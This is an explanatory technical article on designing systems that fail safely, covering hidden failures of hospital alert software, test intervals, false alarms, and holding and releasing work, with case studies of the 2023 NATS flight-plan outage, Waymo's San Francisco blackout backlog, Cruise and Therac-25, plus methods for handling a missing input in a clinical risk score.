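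One remedy is for the hospital's checker to return a result for every order, even when it finds no problem, such as "14 medicines and 2 allergies checked, no match". The release software could then hold any order that arrives without a result. If the checker stopped running, the release software would time out waiting for it. If the checker lost its data, it would report zero medicines checked, which a plausibility check can catch.

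### How often to test

Some components sit idle for long periods, so only a test will show that they have failed. A standard approximation gives the average fraction of time *U* that such a part is failed without anyone knowing:

*U* ≈ λ*T* / 2

Here λ is the rate of failures that nothing else would detect, and *T* is the time between tests. Just after a successful test, the chance that the part has failed is zero. It then grows by about λ per unit of time, reaching about λ*T* just before the next test, so it averages about λ*T*/2 over the interval. On average, a failure stays hidden for half an interval.

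Take a part with one undetected failure in ten years, so λ is 0.1 per year.

| Test interval | Calculation | Fraction of time failed unnoticed | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.1 × 1 / 2 | 5% | About 18 days |
| One day | 0.1 × (1/365) / 2 | About 0.014% | About 72 minutes |

The part breaks equally often in both rows. Daily tests help somebody find out sooner, and until then the system can't hold or stamp anything.

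The approximation is accurate only when λ*T* is small, roughly 0.1 or less. If the part fails once a year and the hospital tests it once a year, the formula gives 50%, while the exact answer for a constant failure rate is about 37%.

The test also has to find every failure. Suppose a daily test finds 90% of them and the other 10% are found only at a yearly inspection. The hidden fraction rises to about 0.5%, nearly forty times the daily figure in the table, and almost all of it comes from failures the daily test misses. Improving the test to catch more of these failures would help far more than running it every hour.

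*U* excludes repair time. A part that takes two days to repair is out of action for longer than *U* indicates, but everyone knows it is out, so the hospital can hold orders or call in the pharmacist.

Software has more trouble meeting the conditions that failures arrive at a constant rate and are unrelated to when the part is needed. FirstEnergy's alarm program, for example, stalled while handling an alarm. If heavy use makes a part more likely to fail, the chance that it will be down in an emergency is higher than *U*. Software also often breaks when somebody changes it or something it depends on, so an upgrade should trigger a test immediately, without waiting for the next scheduled one.

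### Missing alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have run for years with safety alerts missing. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four faults in the clinical decision support software at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, which gives doctors warnings and reminders while they work. They used alert counts from before and after each fault to estimate how many alerts a working system would have produced.

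| Alert | What went wrong | How long it lasted | Estimated effect | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug | The drug's internal code changed and the alert still used the old one | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 alerts missing | It failed during a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | An edit added two stray conditions to the rule | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing | A review of graphs of alert counts |
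| Reminders throughout the system | A software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Users complained |
| Antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, for heart patients | An outside drug-classification service failed | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Users complained |

The two faults that removed alerts lasted for years, while the two that produced extra alerts lasted days or weeks. After the upgrade, the system suggested a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy and doctors reported it, but doctors have nothing to report when a reminder doesn't appear.

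The amiodarone fault was hard to notice because it was partial. Patients already on the drug kept the old code in their records, so their alerts still worked. New patients wouldn't have triggered an alert for a year anyway. Over the whole period the alert fired 23,519 times, about 71% of the expected number. A daily check that the alert had fired at least once would have passed for years, as would a known-answer test using a fictitious patient created before the code changed.

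The records that should have explained the lead alert's fault were unreliable too. The change log, which staff filled in by hand, showed no edit since 2006. An automatic log did record edits, but a bug made it impossible to reconstruct them. The team had to restore old backup tapes, where it found that someone had added conditions on sex and smoking status without filling in the values to match. Those conditions were always false, so the alert never fired. Alerts for one-, three- and four-year-olds kept working, which probably made the gap less obvious.

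The antiplatelet fault is much like the empty list in the invented hospital. After a server restart, the classification service reported that no drugs belonged to the antiplatelet classes. The alert software therefore treated all heart patients as not taking aspirin and prompted doctors to prescribe it. Users noticed almost at once because the empty answer happened to trigger extra alerts. If the same answer had fed a warning against combining aspirin with another drug, the warning would have stopped appearing with no sign of a fault.

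The number of missed tests or injured patients can't be calculated from the number of missing alerts, because one alert can fire several times for the same patient and a doctor may order the test without a reminder. The study didn't measure harm.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who answered, 27 had seen at least one malfunction, and 19 saw one at least once a year. User reports had revealed malfunctions at 24 sites, ongoing testing at nine, and reviews of performance reports at six. Eighteen respondents were not very or not at all confident that their procedures would catch every malfunction before it reached users, and none was totally confident. The respondents came from a professional mailing list and don't represent hospitals in general. They could report only malfunctions that somebody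 had found, and since most discoveries came from users, the survey probably undercounts missing alerts.

Counting alerts is an easy way to find some of these faults. The Boston team graphed all 201 active alerts, and the gap in the lead alert stood out immediately. Silence is stronger evidence of a fault when an alert normally fires often. If the interaction checker usually warns about one order in twenty, a working checker will still pass ten orders in a row without a warning about 60% of the time. It will pass a hundred in a row only about 0.6% of the time, so somebody should investigate if that happens. A working fire alarm that goes off twice a year on average will stay quiet for a given month about 85% of the time, so the only way to check it is to test it.

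### What later studies found

Other hospitals have since reported the same kinds of fault. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) classified 68 cases from 14 US sites. User reports were again the main way of finding them. Many produced false alerts, but missing alerts were also common. In one case, a hospital added a new brand of carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, to its drug list but not to the alert that reminds doctors to check blood levels. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) added nine cases involving the way a drug enters the body, which also included both false and missing alerts. In 2025, *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* still described similar patterns recurring across organisations.

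Detection tools have improved, at least on past data. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* (2023) cites a comparison in which all six statistical methods found the known malfunctions in four decision support systems. Finding a known fault is easier than finding a new one without constant false alarms. Some hospitals monitor live systems. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (2020) describes daily logs and weekly reports for a shingles vaccination alert, so that staff could investigate unexpected changes in the number of alerts.

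Failure counts can also help resolve a dispute about why data is missing. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* (2023) describes drug pumps that stopped receiving their flow rates from the electronic record. Staff reported the problem. Recent upgrades had caused it, but the hospital dismissed that explanation until the pump data showed 80 to 90 failures over two months and then more than 900 in two weeks.

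The hardest case to detect is a working check that runs on wrong data. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has been replacing its old medical record system site by site. Its inspector general's office found that a coding error had sent inaccurate medication and allergy information from sites on the new system to sites still on the old one (*Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally*, 2024). An allergy checker at a site on the old system could therefore respond on time, pass its own tests and still miss an allergy. The Hospitalist reports that a patch in April 2023 fixed the codes on new mail-order prescriptions, but wrong codes stored since October 2020 remained.

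FedScoop's *VA has 'unresolved' patient safety issues with pharmacy software, OIG says* also reports that neither the VA office in charge nor the supplier, Oracle, had tested whether the data was accurate after transmission. By September 2023, about 250,000 veterans had medication orders or allergies in the new system and could be exposed if they visited an old site. The number harmed may be far smaller. The VA OIG also found that nobody had told the affected patients about the risk. A known-answer test could have covered this fault by entering an allergy for a fictitious patient at a new site and then ordering the drug at an old one.

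These studies show that alerts go missing in many places and can stay missing for years. But they collect known cases from hospitals that were willing to look, so they can't provide a reliable estimate of the share of hospital alerts missing today.

### False detection

A detector can also report a loss when the component is fine, and the system then holds orders for no reason. When real failures are rare, even a detector with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the hospital checks its allergy checker once a minute, and one check in 10,000 wrongly reports a failure. That produces about one false alarm a week. If the checker really fails once in ten years, staff will see more than 500 false alarms for each real one.

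The usual way to reduce false alarms is to wait for more evidence. Requiring three failed checks in a row nearly eliminates them if the errors are independent, but often they aren't, because one busy network can delay three heartbeats as easily as one. Waiting also leaves a real failure undetected for longer. The speed-sensor logic that Houtermans describes involves this trade-off, since it drops a sensor only after a disagreement exceeds both a set size and a set duration. Tightening those limits removes bad sensors sooner but also drops more good ones. The 737 MAX alert had the same two-part threshold.

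A second method can often settle the question faster than more waiting. When the checker misses a heartbeat, the hospital's software could immediately send the fictitious amoxicillin order. If the right warning comes back, the heartbeat was probably lost on the way and normal service can continue. The system should hold new orders during the few seconds this takes if it is testing a safety component. When it tests the guideline summariser, it can wait a little longer for the answer.

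The test can also break. Someone cleaning up the patient database might delete the fictitious patient, and every test would then fail even though the checker works. Staff who have investigated several such alarms may stop responding to them, a problem related to alert fatigue.

A hospital can first run the detector in a mode that only records what it would have done, which measures false alarms before they can delay any orders. AISIX has a similar setting for its guardrails, and *Guardrail Behavior* recommends using it to tune them on real traffic before they are enforced. A real failure won't trigger a hold during the trial either, so the trial needs an end date and a person who reads the log every day.

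## Holding an action safely

When a hospital's software detects that its allergy checker is down, it can hold an amoxicillin order. This keeps penicillin away from an allergic patient, but her chest infection may get worse while the order is on hold.

A good hold needs a safe state to wait in, a time limit, someone or something that can release it, and enough capacity to clear the backlog. For the amoxicillin order, the safe state is a patient in bed without her antibiotic, which is safe only for a while. Suppose the hospital sets a limit of one hour. When the hour runs out, the software should page a senior doctor, who can read the record or choose a drug from another family. It shouldn't release the order automatically, because the check would then still fail open, only an hour later. Before the hour is up, the pharmacist can release the order once she has read the allergy list. If that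 takes her five minutes, she can clear twelve orders an hour, far too few for a hospital that writes two hundred.

### One flight plan stops British air traffic control

On 28 August 2023, a busy public holiday, a single flight plan stopped the system that processes flight plans for UK air traffic control. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by an outside panel, reconstructs what happened.

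Airlines file a plan for every flight through controlled airspace, listing the waypoints, or named map positions, along the route. NATS, the company that runs most UK air traffic control, has a program that extracts the British part of each route for the controllers' screens. At 08:32 the program received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, to which a European clearing system had added waypoints. The program found where the flight would enter UK airspace, then searched for where it would leave. It rejected the first two candidate exit points because they weren't in the airline's original plan. The third was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The program matched it to a DVL in the original plan that stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, and so placed the flight's exit from the UK before its entry.

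The program treated this as corrupt data, raised a critical error and disconnected itself from the controllers' system. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. All this took about 20 seconds. The backup had its own hardware, power supply and data feed, which would have helped if a machine had failed, but the fault was in the software that both machines ran.

Controllers use flight data to keep aircraft apart, so a wrong route on the screen can be more dangerous than a missing one. NATS (2023) defended the stop on these grounds in its preliminary report. It later told the panel that the software couldn't determine whether one plan was bad or many were. The error had also interrupted the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue, so the software couldn't pass it to a person. The supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, pointed out that dropping a plan could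 corrupt later updates to the same flight.

The panel accepted that the software had to keep the bad plan from controllers but thought the system should have quarantined it and carried on with the rest. Evidence that arrived after the panel finished its report supports this view. In June 2024 NATS tested the original 2018 version of the software and found that it would have held only the bad plan, sending it for manual processing while continuing to handle the others. A 2021 rewrite had dropped the relevant check, which NATS hadn't known was there.

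### What the buffer and manual entry allowed

After the stop, controllers' own system still held flight data for the next four hours, which gave engineers time to find the fault. But stored data goes out of date as aircraft change speed, height or route, and staff had to enter those changes by hand. The seven terminals for this at the main control centre could together handle about 60 plans an hour, while the automatic system handled 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour.

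NATS therefore used manual entry mainly for aircraft already in the air. It told the panel that even with a larger store, it would have had to restrict flights after about two hours, because by then there would be too many changes to enter. This made the useful time limit about half the nominal one.

NATS held departures because an aircraft at the gate can wait for a computer to restart, while one at cruising altitude can't. From 11:00 it limited UK airspace to 360 flights an hour. It cut the limit to 60 at around 12:30, when the stored data ran out, and to 30 at 13:00. The restrictions covered departures from Europe and neighbouring regions, so flights already crossing the Atlantic kept coming, and staff used the scarce manual capacity to track them.

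Meanwhile, engineers kept restarting the program, but it stopped each time. The switch that delivered flight plans removed a plan from its queue only after the program confirmed receipt. The program always stopped before it could confirm the bad one, so the plan stayed at the front of the queue and the switch sent it again at every new connection.

The person who could do a full restart on site was on call at home, agreed at 10:12 to come in, and arrived at 11:47. Engineers first spoke to the supplier more than four hours after the failure. The supplier then took about 30 minutes to find the answer, which was to move the bad plan to a separate queue. The engineers had already ruled out several causes by then, so an earlier call might have taken longer to produce an answer. Even so, with only four hours of stored data, waiting until the fifth hour to call the supplier was a poor plan. A time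 limit is more useful if it also determines when to call in more help.

Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03. The Civil Aviation Authority estimated that the incident affected more than 700,000 passengers, including about 300,000 whose flights were cancelled. The panel put the cost to airlines at about £65 million and the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. Staff reported no safety incident as a direct result of the failure, so the hold protected people in the air.

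Software that could set aside one bad flight plan would probably have been a better investment than extra staff to enter plans manually. NATS estimated that about 200 more staff could provide 80% of the automatic system's capacity during the busiest seven months, for £10.75 million a year. The system had run for nearly five years before it failed, and five years of that staffing would have cost about £54 million, less than the failure did. But NATS also expected so much manual entry to cause more errors and create an unacceptable safety risk, and the panel agreed that the expansion wasn't justified.

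When the regulator chose which changes to air traffic systems to audit, it mainly considered whether the backup arrangements were safe, not how many flights they could support. The panel recommended giving capacity more weight.

### Waymo and the dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of cars in the area. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the reply.

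On an ordinary day, requests for confirmation usually get a quick answer. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the outage, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars stood in traffic while they waited. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution in the early days of the service, when it had fewer cars.

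Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services. Some lights were out by noon, and the company reported no notable problems at dark signals in the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and told cars to park or return to their depots. It resumed service the next day, except in areas still without power.

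Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a stoppage. In more than 96% of these, the car drove on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the rest. The total includes stops for congestion and other ordinary causes, so it overstates how often cars were stuck at dark lights waiting for confirmation. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, seems to have confused stops with cars when it wrote that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled.

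In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, up from six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a working fire. Seven of the reports involved blocked public transport, including one vehicle that was delayed by 41 minutes.

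Emergency dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. At the time, the city was receiving about 40% more 911 calls than on an average day. Its staff were too busy to record every stalled car, so the incident count is probably too low. The city also acknowledged that it couldn't easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

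Firefighters had to move a Waymo car at the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests that Waymo described, so the backlog doesn't explain that incident.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That fits Waymo's account of the backlog fairly well, because each car followed a cautious rule, but the company kept the service running for nearly an hour after it began to run short of people to answer the cars.

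In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suspected that Waymo also had a poor system for sorting and assigning its cars' requests. He noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Answering requests in order won't help much if the first car in the queue can't move until someone clears the car blocking it.

Smith also suggested that the cars might have lost contact with staff altogether. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. Waymo blamed slow answers from staff, and most of the stopped cars eventually drove on. But extra staff can't help a car that has no connection, so slow answers and lost connections need different plans.

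### How a small shortage becomes a long wait

Waymo hasn't published its hourly requests or the number of people answering them, but invented figures show how such a backlog grows. Suppose 25 people each handle a request in three minutes, or 500 an hour in total. If 600 requests arrive each hour during a blackout, the backlog grows by 100 an hour and reaches 200 after two hours. If staff answer requests in order, a new one then waits 200/500 of an hour, or 24 minutes.

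In general, if *a* requests arrive each hour and staff can handle *c*, with *a* larger than *c*, then after *t* hours:

- requests waiting = (*a* − *c*) × *t*
- wait for a new request = (*a* − *c*) × *t* / *c*

Even a shortage of 100 an hour can leave a car waiting at a junction for 24 minutes, which can hold up many people. The wait keeps growing for as long as the shortage lasts.

| What happens, with 600 requests an hour | Capacity per hour | Waiting after two hours | Wait for a new request |
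|---|---|---|---|
| 25 staff, three minutes per request | 500 | 200 | 24 minutes |
| 25 staff, but the blackout makes requests harder and each takes four minutes | 375 | 450 | 72 minutes |
| Three minutes per request, and ten more staff join after half an hour | 500, then 700 | None | Little or none |

In the last row, 50 requests are waiting when the extra staff arrive, and the larger team clears them in another half hour. Reacting early helps a lot because the queue is still short.

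Staff still have to clear the backlog after a system stops taking new work. Suppose the company suspends rides after two hours and requests fall to 400 an hour. The original 25 staff then reduce the queue by only 100 an hour, so they need two more hours to clear it. San Francisco received most of its reports of stuck cars between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. A slow recovery like this may be part of the reason, although people may also have reported some cars late.

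Held cars can also create more requests. If 200 waiting cars block enough traffic to cause 40 extra requests an hour, the backlog grows by 140 an hour instead of 100, and the new arrivals block more traffic.

On a normal day, cars request help for unrelated reasons, such as roadworks or a lorry blocking a lane. If 800 cars each need help once every four hours, staff receive about 200 requests an hour, and by chance they will receive more than 250 in fewer than one hour in a thousand. Judging by even years of ordinary days, a team that can handle 500 an hour would seem more than large enough. But a blackout gives all the cars the same problem at once, and if each then requests help every 80 minutes, staff receive 600 requests an hour.

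A failed component has the same effect in the hospital. The pharmacist normally sees a few difficult orders an hour, but the software sends her every order when the allergy checker fails. The hospital should therefore plan its capacity for an hour when every order needs checking, and decide in advance which orders she reads first. Putting urgent orders first can protect the sickest patients, but other patients wait longer because she still clears twelve orders an hour.

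NATS faced a much larger gap. At peak periods it received about 900 flight plans an hour, and staff could process only 60 by hand, so it cut the number of flights. This kept the workload manageable but caused serious disruption for passengers. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that it can react sooner. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which makes cars there send fewer confirmation requests.

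That second change shortens the queue, but it also weakens the hold. Waymo has in effect decided that human confirmation added little safety at most dark signals. The 7,000 crossings give some support to that decision, but a count of how often staff told a car not to go would be better evidence.

### Reaching a safe state can hurt someone

Smith objected mainly to where the cars waited. As with the minimal risk condition discussed earlier, stopping does little good if the vehicle stops in the wrong place. He wants the industry standard for automated driving to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. Under that standard, a level 4 car must be able to reach such a condition without human help, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. Smith says a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, is arguably level 3.

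Pulling over, the obvious alternative, can also be dangerous. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries. The software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, which triggered a programmed response to move out of traffic.

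After most minor collisions, that response would have been sensible. The mistake was to treat the move to the roadside as part of stopping. It was a new action that could do harm, so the removal test applies to it too. The car needs to confirm that nobody is under or beside it before pulling over, which makes whatever detects people there a safety component for the manoeuvre. If the car can't confirm this after a crash, it should stay where it is and call for help, even if it blocks the lane.

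Neither stopping in place nor pulling over is always safe for an automated car. At a dark junction, a car with clear sensors and an empty kerb nearby should probably pull over. If hospital software cancels a drug that is already running into a patient's vein because a check has failed, it may cause harm that holding the next dose instead would have avoided.

### What regulators did next

The blackout renewed calls for stricter regulation, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported within days. San Francisco asked the CPUC and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to require emergency plans scaled to a company's fleet size, and to make companies test those plans in exercises with the city. Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's current rulemaking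 needed to address, because the company had already identified improvements.

The city has the better argument on capacity. At a hearing in March 2026, according to SFCTA, Waymo apologised for the disruption and described a new system for prioritising problems. But it declined to disclose how many cars it has for each remote worker, how long the stopped cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. Without those figures, outsiders can't estimate the backlog in the next blackout.

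Later that month US senator Edward Markey (2026) urged the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to investigate driverless car companies' remote assistance operations. He had found that the companies' standards and qualifications for remote assistance workers varied widely.

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless cars after documenting the cars entering active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. It called this unacceptable and said it would meet with the companies by the end of the month.

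Much of what the letter describes is a different kind of failure from the December blackout, which it doesn't mention. At the dark signals, by Waymo's account, the cars recognised the situation but waited too long for a person to respond. A car that drives into a fire scene has failed to recognise the situation, so it may never request help. More remote staff would shorten the queue but wouldn't help a car detect a flare. Either failure can leave an ambulance stuck behind a stopped car.

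California had already adopted new rules by then. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced them on 28 April, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Companies must now answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* adds that local emergency officials can electronically close an area to driverless cars, and a company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of the message. If the company doesn't, the state can restrict or suspend its permit.

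The 30-second rule addresses the case of the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on the phone, but it covers calls from first responders, not the cars' own requests for confirmation. The two-minute rule has a similar gap, because a company can promptly direct a car to leave while the car still sits at a dark junction waiting for someone to answer its request. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) also notes that federal law may override some of the package's design requirements, including the one for a two-way voice link for emergencies.

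The rules also require a manual override for the car. First responders need this because a firefighter can't wait in a queue to move a car away from a hydrant. In other systems, an override that is too easy to use can defeat the hold.

### A hold that one key could lift

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, several of them fatal. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published the standard investigation in 1993, describe two ways the machine stopped after detecting a problem. A "treatment suspend" required a complete reset. After a "treatment pause", the operator could press P, for proceed, and the machine continued with the settings it already had. It forced a suspend only after five pauses.

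Pauses were common and mostly harmless, so operators learned to press the key. In July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine paused after five seconds and displayed that it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed P, and the cycle repeated until the fifth pause triggered a suspend. The manufacturer later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 for a typical single treatment.

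Software errors and missing hardware protections caused the overdoses, but the P key let the operator continue after each pause without finding out whether something was wrong. She wasn't careless by the clinic's standards, since pressing P was normal procedure and the display indicated that the patient had received nothing. The manufacturer eventually made every dose-related stop a full suspend and required operators to re-enter all the settings before restarting.

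Retyping the settings is only a partial remedy, because it takes effort but may not reveal the fault. The person releasing a hold should have to do part of the missing check. In the hospital, staff would soon press a "Continue anyway" button out of habit, as operators did with the P key. The software could show the pharmacist the allergy list and prompt her to record what she found, or to confirm with the patient if the list won't load.

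Some emergencies can't wait, so a doctor treating a patient in shock needs a way to override the hold. Each override should apply to one drug for one patient, and the system should record the doctor's name and reason. The hospital should also count the overrides. If staff override 95 holds out of 100, either the software is holding the wrong orders or staff have stopped looking at the holds, and the hospital should find out which.

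### Releasing what was held

Releasing held actions can cause trouble, because the system has just failed and work has been piling up. NATS mostly handled its restart well, and the hospital could base a procedure on it.

1. *Set aside whatever caused the failure.* NATS couldn't restart until engineers had moved the bad plan to another queue. If one malformed order crashed the allergy checker, the pharmacist should deal with that order by hand.
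2. *Test the repaired part away from live work.* NATS ran its restored system offline for about 50 minutes before reconnecting it. The hospital can send the fictitious amoxicillin order and wait for the right warning.
3. *Check whether the held items are still wanted.* Many airlines had changed their plans during the stop, so NATS staff had to reconcile the data. A doctor may have given up on the amoxicillin and used another antibiotic, and releasing the old order would then treat the patient twice.
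4. *Release the work at a rate the next people can handle.* The restored system processed four hours of flight plans in about nine minutes, but NATS took until the evening to lift all its flight restrictions. A checker that clears 400 orders in a minute could similarly swamp the pharmacy, so the most urgent should go first.

Someone must also have the authority to order these steps. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel found that NATS made decisions jointly and had no single person accountable for managing the incident. It also found that the system's design kept staff from readily verifying the login details of the engineer who had been on call at home. The hospital should name a person for each shift who can release held orders, and make sure that person can log in and read the allergy list while the main system is down.

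People waiting on a held action need to be told early, even if the hold may be short. NATS worried that precautionary warnings would themselves cause disruption, but airlines and airports told the panel they would rather have had them. Several airports first heard of the failure from the news. NATS stopped its briefings at 15:00, soon after the system came back, although flight restrictions remained for another three hours and one airport was still dealing with displaced crews and aircraft a week later. A ward whose antibiotics are four hours late will likewise have patients to reassess after the checker is working again, so the pharmacy should keep someone on the phone until the last late dose has gone out.

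## Proceeding with less

When only the guideline summariser is down, the hospital can still send the doctor her briefing, but someone has to decide how the software handles the gap. The software can leave out the missing part's contribution, estimate it, use older data, or do less until the part comes back.

| Way to go on | Hospital example | Effect on accuracy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | A briefing with no guideline section | The rest stays as accurate as before | The reader needed the part that is gone |
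| Fill in an estimate | A heart-risk score with a typical blood pressure in place of a missing one | Close on average, poor for unusual patients | A guess looks like a measurement |
| Use older data | Last week's kidney result | Good for things that change slowly | The value is wrong just after a sudden change |
| Reduce authority | Automatic release only for a short list of drugs | Little change for the cases still decided | More cases wait for a person |

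Leaving a part out is easiest when the output has sections. In a queue, a patient whose message the triage program can't classify still needs a place. In KinyaMed, the Kinyarwanda triage classifier mentioned earlier, Bayizere puts these patients behind critical cases but ahead of urgent and routine ones. Putting them last would treat a lack of information as a sign of good health.

An older value often works well in place of a missing one. *Dynamic survival prediction of end-stage kidney disease using random survival forests* filled gaps in its test data only with each patient's most recent entry, because clinicians often do the same when a result is unavailable. Last week's kidney result is probably fine for a stable patient, but it could lead to a dangerous dose of gentamicin if the patient's kidneys began to fail yesterday.

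Updating records from old data needs more care than just reading it. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a proposed design for software made of many small agents, lets an agent that has lost a data source work from its local copy under a "caution policy". When the source returns, the agent's changes go through signature and quarantine checks before they join the main record, and the main source's version prevails in any tie. Without such checks, an agent could overwrite a new allergy entry with an outdated list.

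### A risk score with one input missing

Estimates are harder to judge when the output is a single number. For example, a hypothetical score might estimate the chance of heart disease within ten years from age in years, smoking (1 for a smoker, 0 for anyone else) and systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading).

score = −9 + 0.08 × age + 0.7 × smoking + 0.015 × blood pressure

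risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose a 60-year-old smoker's current blood pressure reading is missing. His score before the blood pressure term is −3.5. In this invented population, the average blood pressure is 130, and a person's expected blood pressure is 100 + 0.7 × age + 3 × smoking, or 145 for him. Readings vary around the expected value with a standard deviation of 15, so about 95% of people like him have readings between 115 and 175. He also has a reading of 138 from two years ago, and readings two years apart typically differ by about 12.

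| What the software does | Blood pressure used | Risk | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the term and changes nothing else | 0 | 2.9% | None |
| Fills in the population average | 130 | 17.5% | None |
| Estimates from age and smoking | 145 | 21.0% | 14.5% to 29.4% |
| Uses the reading from two years ago | 138 | 19.3% | 14.3% to 25.5% |

Dropping the blood pressure term makes the answer meaningless, because the formula then treats the man's blood pressure as zero. The bug is easy to write because many programs treat an empty field as zero. The result, 2.9%, is an ordinary risk, so nobody would notice the error by looking at it.

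The range shows whether the missing reading matters for the decision. If the hospital offers treatment above 10%, he qualifies anywhere in the range, and the doctor can go ahead. If it refers patients to a specialist above 20%, the decision depends on the missing reading, so she should take his blood pressure first. With only the single figure of 21.0%, she would have referred him without seeing how easily a reading could change that.

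The range covers only the uncertainty about his blood pressure. It leaves out any error in the formula, and about one patient in twenty will fall outside it even if everything else is right.

### Default values

The simplest estimate is a default, the same value for everybody. Defaults are common for medical conditions because records usually list only the illnesses people have. *Protocol for development and validation of postpartum cardiovascular disease (CVD) risk prediction*, for example, describes a plan to treat a missing entry for diabetes as no diabetes. That is reasonable when the record system is working and a doctor would have entered the diagnosis. During an outage, the same rule would make the system treat every patient as free of diabetes.

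QRISK3, a calculator widely used in the UK, estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. On its public web form, users can leave blood pressure, cholesterol ratio, or height and weight blank. The calculator fills in values typical of people of the same age, sex and ethnicity, and the result carries a note that the score uses estimated data. This is better than using one default for everyone, because the typical blood pressure of a 75-year-old is a poor guess for a 30-year-old. But the result is still a single percentage with no range.

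QRISK3 handles illnesses differently, using tick boxes where an unticked box means no. A woman who doesn't know whether she has chronic kidney disease will leave the box empty, and the calculator treats her the same as a woman who knows she doesn't have it.

### Estimating from the other inputs

Imputation means filling in a missing value with an estimate. Researchers who build a model can do this for thousands of patients at once, but a hospital has to do it for one new patient while the doctor waits. Nijman, Hoogland and colleagues (2020), in *Real-time imputation of missing predictor values in clinical practice*, tested a method that needs only stored averages and covariances, which measure how strongly two inputs rise and fall together. If only age is known, the estimate is:

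estimated blood pressure = average blood pressure + (covariance of blood pressure and age / variance of age) × (patient's age − average age)

With more known inputs, the same calculation uses matrices. It can also use information outside the risk model, such as a kidney result that helps predict blood pressure. The calculation takes little computing power, and the hospital doesn't need to keep other patients' records at hand.

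Using a single best estimate for a missing input can misstate the risk when the formula is curved, as in the invented score. Averaging the risk over all the smoker's plausible blood pressures gives 21.2%, while using his expected blood pressure gives 21.0%. The gap is tiny here but grows when the missing input matters more. Multiple imputation deals with this by drawing several plausible values, calculating the risk for each and averaging the results. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, on hospital patients with COVID-19, uses five draws and suggests reporting the range of probabilities along with the average.

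Multiple imputation is awkward to run for a single patient, though, because standard statistical software generally doesn't let users extract the finished imputation model (*Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data*, 2022). One workaround is to add the new patient to the original data and rerun the imputation. Regression imputation, which stores a separate formula for each input that might go missing, is easier to use at the bedside.

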